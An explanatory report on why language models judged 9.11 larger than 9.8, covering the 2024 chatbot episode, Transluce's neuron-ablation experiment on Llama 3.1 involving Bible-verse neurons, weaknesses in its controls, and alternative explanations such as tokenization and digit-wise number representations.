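# How common text genres in pretraining data interfere with unrelated reasoning in language models

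## What is the problem, and how did it come to notice?

The question "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?" has become the standard example of an odd kind of mistake in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The answer is 9.8, which equals 9.80. In July 2024, several leading chatbots got a similar question wrong, saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. One proposed explanation is that models learn from text full of Bible verses, software versions and dates, all of which can look like 9.11, and then apply the rules of those formats to arithmetic. If so, accurate text can impair reasoning on an unrelated subject, and a search for bad data would not find the cause.

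### The July 2024 episode

The problem came to notice after the Chinese television show "Singer" ranked Sun Nan, with 13.8% of the vote, just ahead of the American singer Chanté Moore, with 13.11%, on 13 July 2024. Some viewers insisted that Moore had the larger share. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans*, hashtags about the dispute drew hundreds of millions of views, and 8% of the 5,191 people in one online poll said 13.11 was larger. Other viewers asked chatbots, which gave the wrong answer much more often than the people polled.

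The Chinese business outlet Yicai asked 12 models whether 9.9 or 9.11 was higher. Eight wrongly answered 9.11, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Baidu's Ernie, MiniMax and Tencent's Yuanbao answered correctly. Zhang's (2024) China Daily column, *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, and TMTPost's *Intelligence of Large Models Comparable to That of a Five-Year-Old Child* report the same result. They very probably describe the same test rather than separate trials.

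Outside China, the question spread on X through Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute, and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI. *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), a South China Morning Post story reprinted in The Star, reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral AI's chatbot answered 9.11.

The exact scores deserve little weight, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and none of these reports gives the number of attempts per model. The same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The Star reported that Doubao answered correctly, with a helpful example about money, while Yicai reported that it answered wrongly. When Sixth Tone tested ChatGPT, the answers seemed random. In *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person tested GPT-4o on 20 August and said the problem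 was fixed, but another then tried it and was again told that 9.11 was larger.

This elementary error drew attention because the same models could solve much harder problems. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put it first among the examples in *Jagged Intelligence*, a post about models that solve complex mathematics but fail at very simple tasks. *Number Cookbook* (2024) likewise contrasts the error with models' ability to solve Olympiad-level problems. Goodside thought progress made such errors more shocking, because once the well-known ones become rare, the remaining ones startle people more, so that "any reduction in frequency is also a delayed increase in severity." Most models no longer make the error (in *Which number is larger?*, Opper's poll of AI models, 41 of 48 votes went to 9.9, the correct answer), but Ni (2026) still uses it in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* to introduce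 the whole subject of number errors.

Rewording the question often changed the answer. The technology site TechNode reported that ChatGPT and Kimi, both wrong at first, answered correctly once users added "in terms of numerical value". Kimi and another Chinese chatbot, Baixiaoying, corrected themselves when a user took them through the problem step by step. Sixth Tone found that ChatGPT did better at comparing 13.80 with 13.11 than 13.8 with 13.11. But asking for a numerical comparison did not always work. In *Issue with Number Comparison in ChatGPT*, another forum thread, a user asked which of "the numbers" was larger and got the reply "Mathematically, 9.11 is greater than 9.9." Changes that do not affect the meaning may also matter. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), a study of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared the same question with and without "Q:" in front. It used 9.8 because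 the failure was most severe with that number.

Some of these corrections are weak evidence. Most of the models Yicai tested changed their answers when reporters challenged them, but the question had only two possible answers, so a model that dropped its first answer could only switch to the other.

### Two ways to read 9.11

Part of the trouble is that the string really is ambiguous. Zhu Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, a blog post for a model-testing tool, gives several settings in which 9.11 comes after 9.9. The same settings work for 9.8:

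| Reading | What 9.8 and 9.11 stand for | Bigger or later |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal number | 9.80 and 9.11 | 9.8 |
| Software version | releases 8 and 11 in the version 9 series | 9.11 |
| Chapter and verse | chapter 9, verse 8 and verse 11 | 9.11 |
| Month and day | 8 September and 11 September | 9.11 |
| Section number | sections 8 and 11 of chapter 9 | 9.11 |

As decimals, 9.11 is 9 + 11/100 and 9.8 is 9 + 8/10, so 9.8 is larger. In all the other rows of the table, each is a label made of two whole numbers separated by a dot. Such labels sort by their first numbers and, if those tie, by their second. Both first numbers here are 9, and 11 comes after 8, so 9.11 comes after 9.8.

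The decimal reading and the label reading agree on which number is larger most of the time, which is one reason a confusion between them could go unnoticed. They agree whenever both strings have the same number of digits after the dot, and also on some pairs that don't, such as 9.5 and 9.75. They disagree only when the string with fewer digits after the dot is the larger decimal, as with 9.8 and 9.11.

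Sixth Tone's success with 13.80 is therefore less informative, because the extra zero makes both readings pick the same winner. A model that still read the numbers as labels would answer correctly. So would a model that had no notion of verses or versions and just compared the digits after the dot as whole numbers. Zhang passed on this second explanation in China Daily as an early guess, saying that when models compare 9.11 with 9.9, they find that 9 equals 9 and then compare 11 with 9. The wrong answer alone cannot show whether a model is reading the numbers as labels or comparing the digits as whole numbers.

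Asking which of two numbers is bigger, with no other context, is a question about size, and only reading them as decimals answers it. People comparing versions or verses ask which is newer or comes later. Zhu Liang comes close to defending 9.11 as a fair answer, arguing that without context a model has to guess which reading the user has in mind. But the chatbots' own explanations are also hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply read the numbers as labels. ChatGPT's reply to Sixth Tone gave 13.11 as the larger number because it had a higher value "when comparing the digits after the decimal point," which describes the numbers as decimals but orders them as labels.

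In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, an essay on why people enjoy silly AI answers, Sarkar (2025) calls the appeal to versions and dates the "alternative context defence". Sarkar finds it brittle because adding context to the question may not fix the answer, while a small change that adds no context may. Sarkar observed this but did not measure it, though the forum reports support it. A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat version numbers as decimals. When Zhu Liang asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025 which *version* was bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, it answered 9.9 and explained the mathematics.

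### Pretraining, neurons and features

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first and longest, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, the corpus. The text is split into tokens, which are often a word, part of a word or a short run of digits, so 9.11 may become "9", "." and "11". After each round of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model picks up whatever helps with prediction, and nobody programs in the rules of arithmetic or of citing scripture. Later training, on example conversations among other things, turns the model into a chatbot.

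Current pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens, mostly from the open web, and their owners often have only a rough idea of what is in them. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to sort web pages by topic and by format (a page's style, intent and venue). The two were nearly independent, with an overlap of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a page about software can be a manual, a forum thread or an advertisement.

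Format in this sense is close to what linguists call genre or register. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) gives discussion forums, news articles and poems as examples, and ranks genre among the most important predictors of how language varies. In this report, a genre is any kind of text with its own recurring format and conventions, even one as narrow as release notes or scripture citations.

A neuron is a small unit inside the model. At each token it has an activation, a number that may be high for some kinds of text and close to zero for the rest. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published a short description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with the model trained to write them.

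One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a particular mixture of many activations, that responds to a recognisable property of the text. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, lists a Llama-3.1-8B feature labelled "references to biblical texts and verses" and a feature from GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, that responds to mentions of the September 11 attacks. Language models wrote these labels too, and they are best read as rough summaries of the passages that activate each feature.

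### The hypothesis

With those terms in hand, the genre explanation of the 9.11 error is a chain of four links:

1. A genre, such as scripture or release notes, is common in the pretraining corpus.
2. The model therefore forms internal features for that genre.
3. Those features also respond to a string that merely looks like the genre, such as the 9.11 in an arithmetic question.
4. Their response changes the answer, from the one that fits the decimal reading to the one that fits the label reading.

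Each link needs its own evidence, and it is quite possible for three of them to hold and the fourth to fail.

It is hard to measure how common a genre is, because web corpora come without genre labels, many pages belong to no clear genre, and, as *Beyond the English Web* notes, human annotators agree rather poorly about them. The 24 formats that Wettig and colleagues use, such as "Tutorials" and "Academic Writing", are far too broad to pick out scripture citations. The total amount of scripture is probably the wrong quantity to measure anyway, since prices and measurements also fill the web with decimals. It should matter more how often a string shaped like 9.11 is a label rather than a quantity, perhaps only in sentences that compare two such strings. *Register Always Matters* (2025) found that small models trained on different registers of web text differed substantially in their benchmark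 scores. This shows that the mix of genres affects what a model can do, but not that one genre causes a particular mistake.

There is better evidence that models represent genre at all. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) ran passages through the language model Mistral-7B, averaged its internal activity over each passage, and trained simple classifiers to identify the genre from those averages. They scored the results by F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and reaches 1 when there are none. The best classifier scored 0.98 on machine-written passages in five categories (instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative and code). On web texts in eight categories, which resemble each other more, the best score was 0.71. Classifiers did worse when they used a version of the model with random internal numbers, so pretraining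 had contributed to the result. However, the study tested broad genres and whole passages, whereas a scripture citation is only a few characters long. A classifier can also find information that the model never uses.

Testing the look-alike step requires observing the model's internal activity while it handles the arithmetic question itself. Researchers did this with Llama 3.1 in 2024 and found activity in neurons associated with Bible verses and dates. This finding accounts for most of the genre explanation's popularity.

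Even clear evidence that a feature responds to 9.11 doesn't explain the model's answer, because the feature may have no effect on the next word. To test for an effect, researchers switch off the suspected neurons or features, which is called ablation, and check whether the answer changes more than it does when they switch off randomly chosen ones.

The claim about frequency is the easiest to overlook, but it affects which repair would work. Suppose that verse features do push a model towards 9.11, but would push just as hard if the corpus contained a tenth as much scripture. Reducing the amount of scripture would then help very little, and the repair would have to come after pretraining.

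### False text and missing knowledge

False text can produce equally silly answers when a chatbot repeats it. Sarkar traces a chatbot's advice to glue cheese to pizza back to a joke on Reddit, and its advice to eat rocks to a satirical article in the Onion. The genre hypothesis doesn't require false text. Matthew 9:11 does come after Matthew 9:8, and version 9.11 does come out after version 9.8, so a filter that removed every untrue sentence from the corpus would leave this text in place.

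The other possible fault is that the models had never learned how decimals work. *Number Cookbook* suggests otherwise, comparing the models to a careless student who knows the method but still gets the sum wrong, and the rewordings of July 2024 mostly fit that comparison. ChatGPT and Kimi answered correctly after the phrase "in terms of numerical value", which doesn't explain place value, though it may have helped partly by hinting that the first answer was wrong. The step-by-step corrections are somewhat better evidence that the models knew how decimals work, since the user supplied the order of the steps and the model had to do the comparison.

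Ni instead classes the error as a failure to map a written number onto its value, and blames tokenization. If that is right for a given model, the model may have no sound ability to compare decimals that Bible verses could interfere with. The genre hypothesis requires that the model could have compared 9.8 with 9.11 correctly, but failed because the string looked like something else, such as a Bible verse reference.

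## What did looking inside Llama 3.1 show about Bible verses and dates?

In October 2024, the non-profit lab Transluce released a tool that shows which neurons are active while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers a question and lets the user switch them off. *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface* describes the tool. When Transluce used it to examine how the model answered whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, it found active neurons associated with Bible verses and dates. Switching off 500 neurons associated with Bible verses raised the model's accuracy on a large set of similar questions from 55% to 76%.

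That is a big improvement for such a small change to the model. Whether it supports the genre explanation depends on what those 500 neurons respond to, and on whether the model got better at comparing decimals or just became less likely to choose 9.11.

### How the neurons got their descriptions

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. That is too many for people to examine by hand, so Choi and colleagues, also at Transluce, automated the job. They ran a million chatbot conversations and ten billion tokens of web text through the model and kept the excerpts that produced each neuron's highest activations. Activations can also be negative, so they kept the excerpts with the lowest values too and described the two sets separately.

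A language model then described what 10 to 20 of these excerpts had in common. It did this 25 times for each end of each neuron. A second model used each description alone to predict the neuron's activations on new excerpts, and the description that gave the best predictions went into the database. On a sample of 100 neurons, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.61 with the real activations, compared with 0.55 when a human expert wrote the descriptions.

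The descriptions are about as good as a person's, but they mostly cover each neuron's strongest activations. For example, a neuron might respond very strongly to Leviticus and moderately to a hundred other things, but its description would mention only Leviticus. Choi and colleagues noticed that the neurons with the most influence on an answer can be active at levels too low for the descriptions to cover. They also found "bible" neurons that fired on text unrelated to the Bible.

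Features have the same problem. Neuronpedia lists one from the same model with two machine-written labels, "religious texts" and another that mentions chapter-and-verse markers such as "1:16". The genre explanation needs something like the second label, because religious prose in general has no rule that puts 11 after 8. Even then the match is loose, because English Bibles usually print a colon between chapter and verse, and 9.11 looks more like a software version than a verse.

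### What the interface flagged

When Transluce asked Llama whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger, an automatic "AI linter" grouped the active neurons by their descriptions and flagged three themes: the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses.

Bible verses come with a rule that puts 9.11 after 9.8. Gravity doesn't, because falling objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, and that 9.8 is an ordinary decimal. Americans write the date of the September 11 attacks as 9/11, so the September 11 neurons could matter because they push the model towards reading the numbers as dates. They could also matter just because 9.11 is a very familiar string, which would make the model more likely to write it without any ordering rule.

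Neurons described as being about climbing also fired on the question, but they did not affect the answer. North American climbing grades are read as labels rather than decimals, so a 5.11 route is harder than a 5.8. Someone who had seen only the list of active neurons could therefore have blamed climbing guides for the error as plausibly as scripture.

### Estimating each neuron's contribution

To separate the neurons that matter from those that merely fire, the interface uses neuron attribution, an estimate of how much one neuron contributes to a chosen output token. If *a* is the neuron's activation and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token, then

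attribution = *a* × (d log *p* / d*a*)

The part in brackets is the gradient, the rate at which log *p* changes when the activation changes very slightly. Multiplying it by *a* estimates how far log *p* would fall if the neuron were silenced (its activation set to zero), assuming the rate stays constant. For example, an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 give an attribution of 0.6, so silencing the neuron should multiply the token's probability by e^−0.6, or about 0.55. A negative attribution means that the neuron made the token less likely.

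The third token of the model's answer to this question is the natural one to examine. Both "9.8" and "9.11" start with "9" and ".", so the answers first differ at the third token, which is either "8" or "11".

The method is popular because it is fast. Testing every neuron directly would take 458,752 extra runs of the model for each question, whereas one backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives all the gradients at once. However, the method assumes that log *p* changes in a straight line as the activation falls to zero, which is often false. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a simple example in which the output levels off as the input grows. Reducing the input from 1 to 0 changes the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034 because the curve is almost flat there. Gradient times input is therefore also 0.034, which makes an input that accounts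 for almost all of the output look irrelevant.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where such errors come from. They studied attribution patching, a close relative that compares a neuron's activation with its value on a second input instead of with zero. For a single neuron that goes silent, their analysis amounts to adding the next term of the expansion:

change in log *p* = −*ag* + ½*a*²*h* + smaller terms

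Here *g* is the gradient and *h* is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. Attribution keeps the first term and drops the rest. If the second term is about as large as the first, the estimate may have the wrong sign. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between how sharply the neuron's own response bends and the relevant curvature, which arises in later layers, so measuring that bend does little to correct the estimate. Computing the full curvature works much better, and a version of this correction cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

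*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the uncorrected estimates with direct interventions on the connections between a model's parts. The estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the real effects (R² of 0.27) and were about twice as large as those effects on average. They can also miss important parts altogether. *AtP* (2024) describes how this happens in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. An attention weight already close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change, so the gradient is tiny even where a full intervention would have a large effect.

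Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got better estimates by calculating gradients through a simplified copy of the model, with straight-line replacements for its curved parts. They found about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that almost fully account for how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. But high attribution still did not guarantee an effect. In a case study on US state capitals, they altered six groups of high-attribution neurons in turn. Five groups changed the model's top answer, but the group associated with the concept of a state did not.

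The sensible approach is to shortlist neurons by attribution and then intervene on them directly. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows this order, scoring neurons over 400 examples before testing the candidates causally. Neurons interact, so the effect of switching off 500 together may not equal the sum of 500 separate estimates. This makes direct tests, like the one Transluce ran, even more important for large groups.

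### The ablation experiment

Transluce wrote questions that compared X.Y with X.Z. X ran from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13, which gives 320 pairs, such as 9.8 and 9.11 or 14.6 and 14.12. It put each pair into two question templates and in both orders, for a total of 1,280 queries. Then it measured how often the model answered correctly with different neurons switched off:

| Neurons switched off | Accuracy |
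|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 54–57% |
| 500 Bible-verse neurons | 76% |
| Bible, date and phone-version neurons combined | 77% or 79% |

The write-up reports 77% for the combined set in its text and 79% in its table. The difference is about 26 queries and does not affect any conclusion here.

When Z had only one digit, as in 9.8 against 9.6, accuracy was 100%, so the model evidently understood the question and could follow the templates. But both readings give the same answer here, so this result does not show that the model understood place value.

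The 55% accuracy is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that always named the first number would also get 50%, because every pair appears in both orders. This average could come from a model that gives both answers nearly equal probability on every question, or from one that is reliably right with some numbers or wordings and reliably wrong with others.

Switching off the Bible neurons produced a net gain of about 270 correct answers, far more than chance variation between samples of this size would produce. Switching off random neurons changed almost nothing. The gain was less than half of the 576 or so errors, so something else must account for the remaining 300, unless the 500 Bible neurons were only some of the relevant ones.

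The 1,280 queries are less varied than their number suggests, because they use only 16 combinations of Y and Z, repeated with 20 different whole numbers in front. But this repetition also means that only 16 queries contain 9.11, so the fame of September 11 cannot explain much of the error rate or much of the improvement. The errors also occur on strings like 14.12, which aren't associated with a famous event.

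The random control is weaker than it looks, because 500 neurons are only about 0.1% of the total. If comparing decimals depends on a couple of hundred neurons, as verb agreement does in Arora and colleagues' work, a random draw of 500 would include none of them most of the time. Switching off those 500 would then leave the answers unchanged, whether or not the Bible neurons contribute to the error. A stricter control would switch off 500 neurons that are just as active on the question, or have equally high attributions, but whose descriptions are about something without an ordering rule.

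The random-ablation control does help with another concern, that ablation itself disturbs the model. Researchers can switch a neuron off by setting it to zero or by holding it at its average value over other text. Arora and colleagues mostly used averages, since zeros can put the rest of the model in a state that doesn't normally occur. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the scores for a part of a model can depend on the method used. Ablating random neurons left accuracy at 54–57%, so the act of switching neurons off is unlikely to be what helps, though this result can't rule that out for highly active neurons.

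### Do 3,990 Bible descriptions mean a lot of Bible in the corpus?

The database contains about 917,000 descriptions, two for each neuron, and 3,990 of them (roughly 0.4%) are Bible-related. This percentage doesn't measure how much of Llama's pretraining text is scripture, so it isn't evidence for the first link in the genre explanation, that the genre is common.

The excerpts behind the descriptions came from conversations and web text that Choi and colleagues chose, not from the corpus that Meta used for pretraining. The descriptions also show what a neuron responds to most strongly, not how often it fires, so a neuron that fires once in ten million tokens gets the same kind of description as one that fires in every sentence.

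There is no reason to expect the number of neurons a model devotes to a genre to be proportional to the amount of text. A specialised neuron is useful when it improves predictions. Scripture has distinctive names, archaic grammar and passages that recur word for word across thousands of sites, so its share of neurons could easily exceed its share of tokens. A bland genre of the same size might have fewer neurons. The count also includes everything Bible-related, which may cover much besides citations, and it can include two descriptions of the same neuron.

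The number does show that Llama has many neurons that respond strongly to biblical material. Measuring how common verse citations were in pretraining would mean counting them in the corpus. Finding which documents shaped a given neuron is a separate problem that requires different methods.

### Other ways to explain the improvement

Transluce did not present the experiment as proof that Bible verses cause the error, and it offered several alternatives of its own.

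One possible alternative explanation is that any strong activity unrelated to arithmetic may make the comparison harder, and the Bible neurons happen to be very active. If so, the order of verses doesn't matter, and silencing an equally active group of neurons with no ordering rule should help just as much. Switching off the gravity neurons would be a good test. They respond to the same question, but 9.8 metres per second squared is a decimal quantity, so the genre explanation gives no reason to expect an improvement.

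A reader commenting on Transluce's founders' letter reported something similar with spelling. Llama answered zero when asked how many *r*s there are in "berry". The reader found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed them, Llama correctly answered two. This is one question with no random control, so it proves little, and it is consistent with both explanations. The string did resemble something from another kind of text, but rupees have no rule that would make the count zero, so if the neurons did cause the mistake, they did it by interfering with the counting.

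Another possibility is that the neurons have several functions. A neuron that responds most strongly to Bible verses might also respond to the number 11, or to any pair of whole numbers with punctuation between them. Switching it off would remove those responses too, and the effect would be wrongly attributed to Bible verses. This fits fairly well with the result for the combined set, where adding date and phone-version neurons to the Bible set raised accuracy by only one to three more points. If verses, dates and versions each pushed the model towards 9.11 through separate neurons, we might expect a larger gain. The small gain suggests that either dates and versions hardly matter or the "Bible" neurons already include those that handle numbered labels in general.

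The second reading would still explain the interference by genre, but the genre would be numbered labels, with the Bible only its most recognisable example. That would change the practical advice, because removing scripture from the corpus would leave the version numbers, dates and section headings that sustain the same neurons. The date neurons may also be active simply because Llama's standard chat format puts a header with two dates before the user's question.

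*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that a model's most active neurons do most of its computation and are about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders, separate networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a model. This makes it more reasonable to work with neurons, which many researchers had supposed were harder to interpret. But a particular neuron's label may still be wrong for an unusual input, and "which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11" is very different from the passages on which the Bible neurons' labels are based.

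Transluce also raised the issue of overfitting to the test set. If researchers try several groups of neurons, or several group sizes, and report the one that does best on a set of questions, its score on those questions will tend to overstate how well it works in general. The usual precaution is to choose the neurons on one set and measure the effect on another. Arora and colleagues, for instance, selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 others. Here the held-out questions would need different digits after the dot, because comparing 13.8 with 13.11 is nearly the same problem as comparing 12.8 with 12.11.

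Under all of these alternatives, the neurons still affect the answer. The experiment is better evidence of this than a list of active neurons or attributions could be, but it doesn't establish what kind of effect they have. Repairing the error by changing the model's internals is also weak evidence about what caused it, since later researchers repaired the same error in the same model by intervening on attention instead.

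### The shorter number is always right

Another weakness is that X.Y is the larger number in all 1,280 queries, because Y is always a single digit of at least 6 and Z is always a two-digit number of at most 13. A program that always chose the shorter string would therefore score 100%.

The rise from 55% to 76% could therefore mean that the model compared decimals better, or only that it became less likely to choose the longer number, or any number ending in 10, 11, 12 or 13. If the "Bible" neurons simply make the model more likely to write "11", switching them off would produce the same improvement without any gain in reasoning. Running the queries in both orders controls for a preference for the first or second number, but not for a preference for the shorter one.

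The case study of state capitals used a more revealing intervention. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and turned a single neuron up or down. In most cases, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. Of all the words the model could have produced, this was the one that the neuron's supposed role predicted. The question about 9.8 and 9.11 has only two plausible answers, so anything that weakens the wrong one will appear to fix the error.

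The missing control is simple. Keep the same long numbers and make them correct, by comparing X.0 with X.10 to X.13, and X.1 with X.11 to X.13. (X.1 and X.10 are equal, so that pair has to go.) With the same 20 values of X, two templates and both orders, this comes to 560 queries. Questions with equal numbers of digits, such as 9.80 against 9.11, would make a useful addition. The two accounts predict different results:

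| Question | Correct answer | If the model compares better | If it merely avoids the longer number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 | accuracy rises | accuracy rises |
| 9.1 or 9.12 | 9.12 | no loss | accuracy falls |
| 9.80 or 9.11 | 9.80 | no loss | little change |

Accuracy alone might not reveal the shift. Comparing 9.1 with 9.12 is probably easy for the model, since the decimal reading and the label reading agree, so a moderate push towards the shorter number might not flip its answer. It would be better to record the probabilities of the two answers as well. If silencing the Bible neurons lowers the probability of the longer number by a similar factor whether it is right or wrong, the neurons just make certain strings more likely and don't interfere with the comparison.

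Switching these neurons off while the model answers questions about Bible verses would test their connection with scripture. If they encode the rule that verse 11 follows verse 8, the model should get worse at identifying whether Matthew 9:8 or Matthew 9:11 comes later, with much less effect on questions about two releases of a phone's software. If accuracy falls equally on both kinds of question, "Bible neurons" is the wrong name for them. If it falls on neither, the neurons probably never encoded the ordering rule.

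## Could something other than genre explain the error?

Several explanations of the 9.11 error don't involve Bible verses, dates or software versions. The most common one is tokenization. Others are the way models store numbers, the layout of the prompt, and a failure to report an answer that the model has already worked out. Most of these could be true alongside the genre explanation, because they concern different steps between reading 9.11 and answering.

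### Tokenization

Ni attributes the error to comparing the numbers token by token. Llama 3's tokens for 9.8 and 9.11 differ only at the end, so this method compares 8 with 11 and picks 9.11 as the larger number.

If the token "11" causes the error, models that split 11 into "1" and "1" should get the question right. Many models do split it. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini use one token per digit, while Llama 3 has a single token for 11. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of arithmetic mistakes, reports that Gemma 3 also splits numbers into single digits.

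*Which one is larger?* (2025), a personal test log, tests ten models or settings on whether 3.11 or 3.9 is larger. Gemma 3 27B got it wrong, and so did newer Mistral and Qwen models. The log has one attempt per model, mostly on compressed copies, so we can't tell from it how often they fail. But if the error depended on a single token for 11, Gemma 3 should not have made it even once.

The tester used 3.9 and 3.11 instead of 9.9 and 9.11 because developers might have trained models on the original question by then. However, 3.9 and 3.11 are also releases of the programming language Python, and GPT-5's answer included this fact when the model had time to reason. Models were therefore more likely than usual to read these numbers as labels, especially the Qwen model, which was built for coding.

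A weaker version of the tokenization account is still possible. A model that sees "1" and "1" can still treat them as a two-digit whole number, which is always larger than a one-digit one. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* found a similar distortion between one-digit and two-digit numbers in every model it covered, including Llama 3, where 9 and 10 take one token each. An extra character therefore seems to be enough to cause the distortion. But this version attributes the error to a tendency to compare whole numbers, which has little to do with the tokenizer.

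Tokenization affects arithmetic in general. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch on the same data, with different tokenizers. On problems with three-digit numbers, the model that read single digits scored 26%, and the one with Llama 3's tokenizer scored 7%. On one-digit problems, they scored 76% and 72%. The post opens with the question about 9.9 and 9.11 but doesn't test it, and the gap in scores between decimal and whole-number problems was about the same for every tokenizer.

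The same researchers also made Llama 3 group digits from the right, so that 12345 became "12" and "345" instead of "123" and "45". Its average accuracy on addition rose from 70% to 79%. This wouldn't help with 9.11, because the "11" stays in one piece whichever end the grouping starts from.

*AI-rithmetic* examined misalignment errors, in which a model combines digits from the wrong columns. For some models, including GPT-4o, these errors rose and fell with the length of the numbers in a way that suggested a link to multi-digit tokens. Yet models with single-digit tokenizers made more misalignment errors overall. Aligning the 8 in 9.8 with the last digit of 9.11 is roughly this type of mistake, so a single-digit tokenizer may not prevent it.

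A proper test would train two models that differ only in their tokenizers and then ask both to compare 9.8 and 9.11. Changing the tokenizer of a finished model is a poor substitute. *Number Cookbook* reports that making such changes while fine-tuning existing models (training them further on a particular task) gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, apparently because the changes disrupted what the models had already learned.

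The best evidence that tokenization isn't the whole cause is that the answer can change while the tokens for the two numbers stay the same. In TechNode's report, adding "in terms of numerical value" corrected ChatGPT and Kimi without changing how either number is split. The opposite error, reading versions as decimals, is also hard to explain by tokens alone, because models that simply compared 11 with 9 should find the version question easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this error when Zhu Liang asked about versions, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 but justified it as if the versions were decimals.

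### Numbers stored digit by digit

Perhaps models track only a number's digits and never work out its size. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) tested this on whole numbers with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

They trained probes, which are simple formulas that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Each probe looked for one digit. Levy and Geva placed the ten possible digits around a circle, like the hours on a clock, with the digit *t* at the point

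(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10))

Each probe mapped the model's activity to a point on a plane, and the point's angle gave the digit. On numbers not seen in training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. A probe for the whole number, with 2,000 positions around one circle, succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit-by-digit pattern is not just a by-product of tokenization, because it appears both in Llama, which has a single token for each number up to 999, and in Mistral, which has one token per digit.

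Llama's mistakes fit this explanation. Levy and Geva had it compare numbers that differed in only one digit. It was wrong 8% of the time when the hundreds digit differed, 3% for the tens and 6% for the units. If it were comparing sizes, it should have made far fewer mistakes on pairs like 121 and 821 than on pairs like 121 and 122.

To check that the model uses these digits, Levy and Geva altered its internal activity to move one digit halfway round the circle, which should turn 375 into 325. They then had the model complete "375 + 0 =". The answer changed exactly as intended in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. A random number would match the intended answer 0.1% of the time. The digits therefore affect the answer, but because exact matches were uncommon, the model may also represent the number in other ways, as they acknowledge.

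*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* cites this result as a reason why models rank 9.11 above 9.8. But storing digits separately doesn't produce the error by itself. Comparing digit by digit is the standard method for decimals, and it gives the right answer here because 8 is larger than 1 in the first decimal place. The answer is wrong only if the model lines up the digits after the decimal point as it would for whole numbers, comparing 08 with 11. Something else has to explain why it lines them up that way. Levy and Geva left fractions for later work, so their experiments don't show how a model lines up the digits after a decimal point.

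### Part number, part string

Models may also treat a number partly as a quantity and partly as a string of characters. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, then compared the ratings with two measures of distance.

The first was edit distance, the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The other was numerical:

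*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − exp(−|log *x* − log *y*|)

This equals one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, apart from a tiny adjustment that lets the formula handle zero. By this measure, 785 is closer to 791 (0.008) than to 685 (0.13), but by edit distance it is closer to 685, because only one digit differs.

The models' ratings reflected both numerical distance and edit distance. Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. When Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers inside "str()", which programmers use to mark a string, the share explained by edit distance alone rose to 31%. With "int()", which marks a whole number, it fell to about 16%, so even an explicit label did not remove the influence of edit distance.

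This mixture sometimes led to wrong decisions. The researchers told models that they needed a chemical at 785 parts per million and offered test tubes at 685 and 791. Across many such questions, Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with the more similar digits 37% of the time, compared with 11% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.02% for GPT-4o. With five-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose to 47%.

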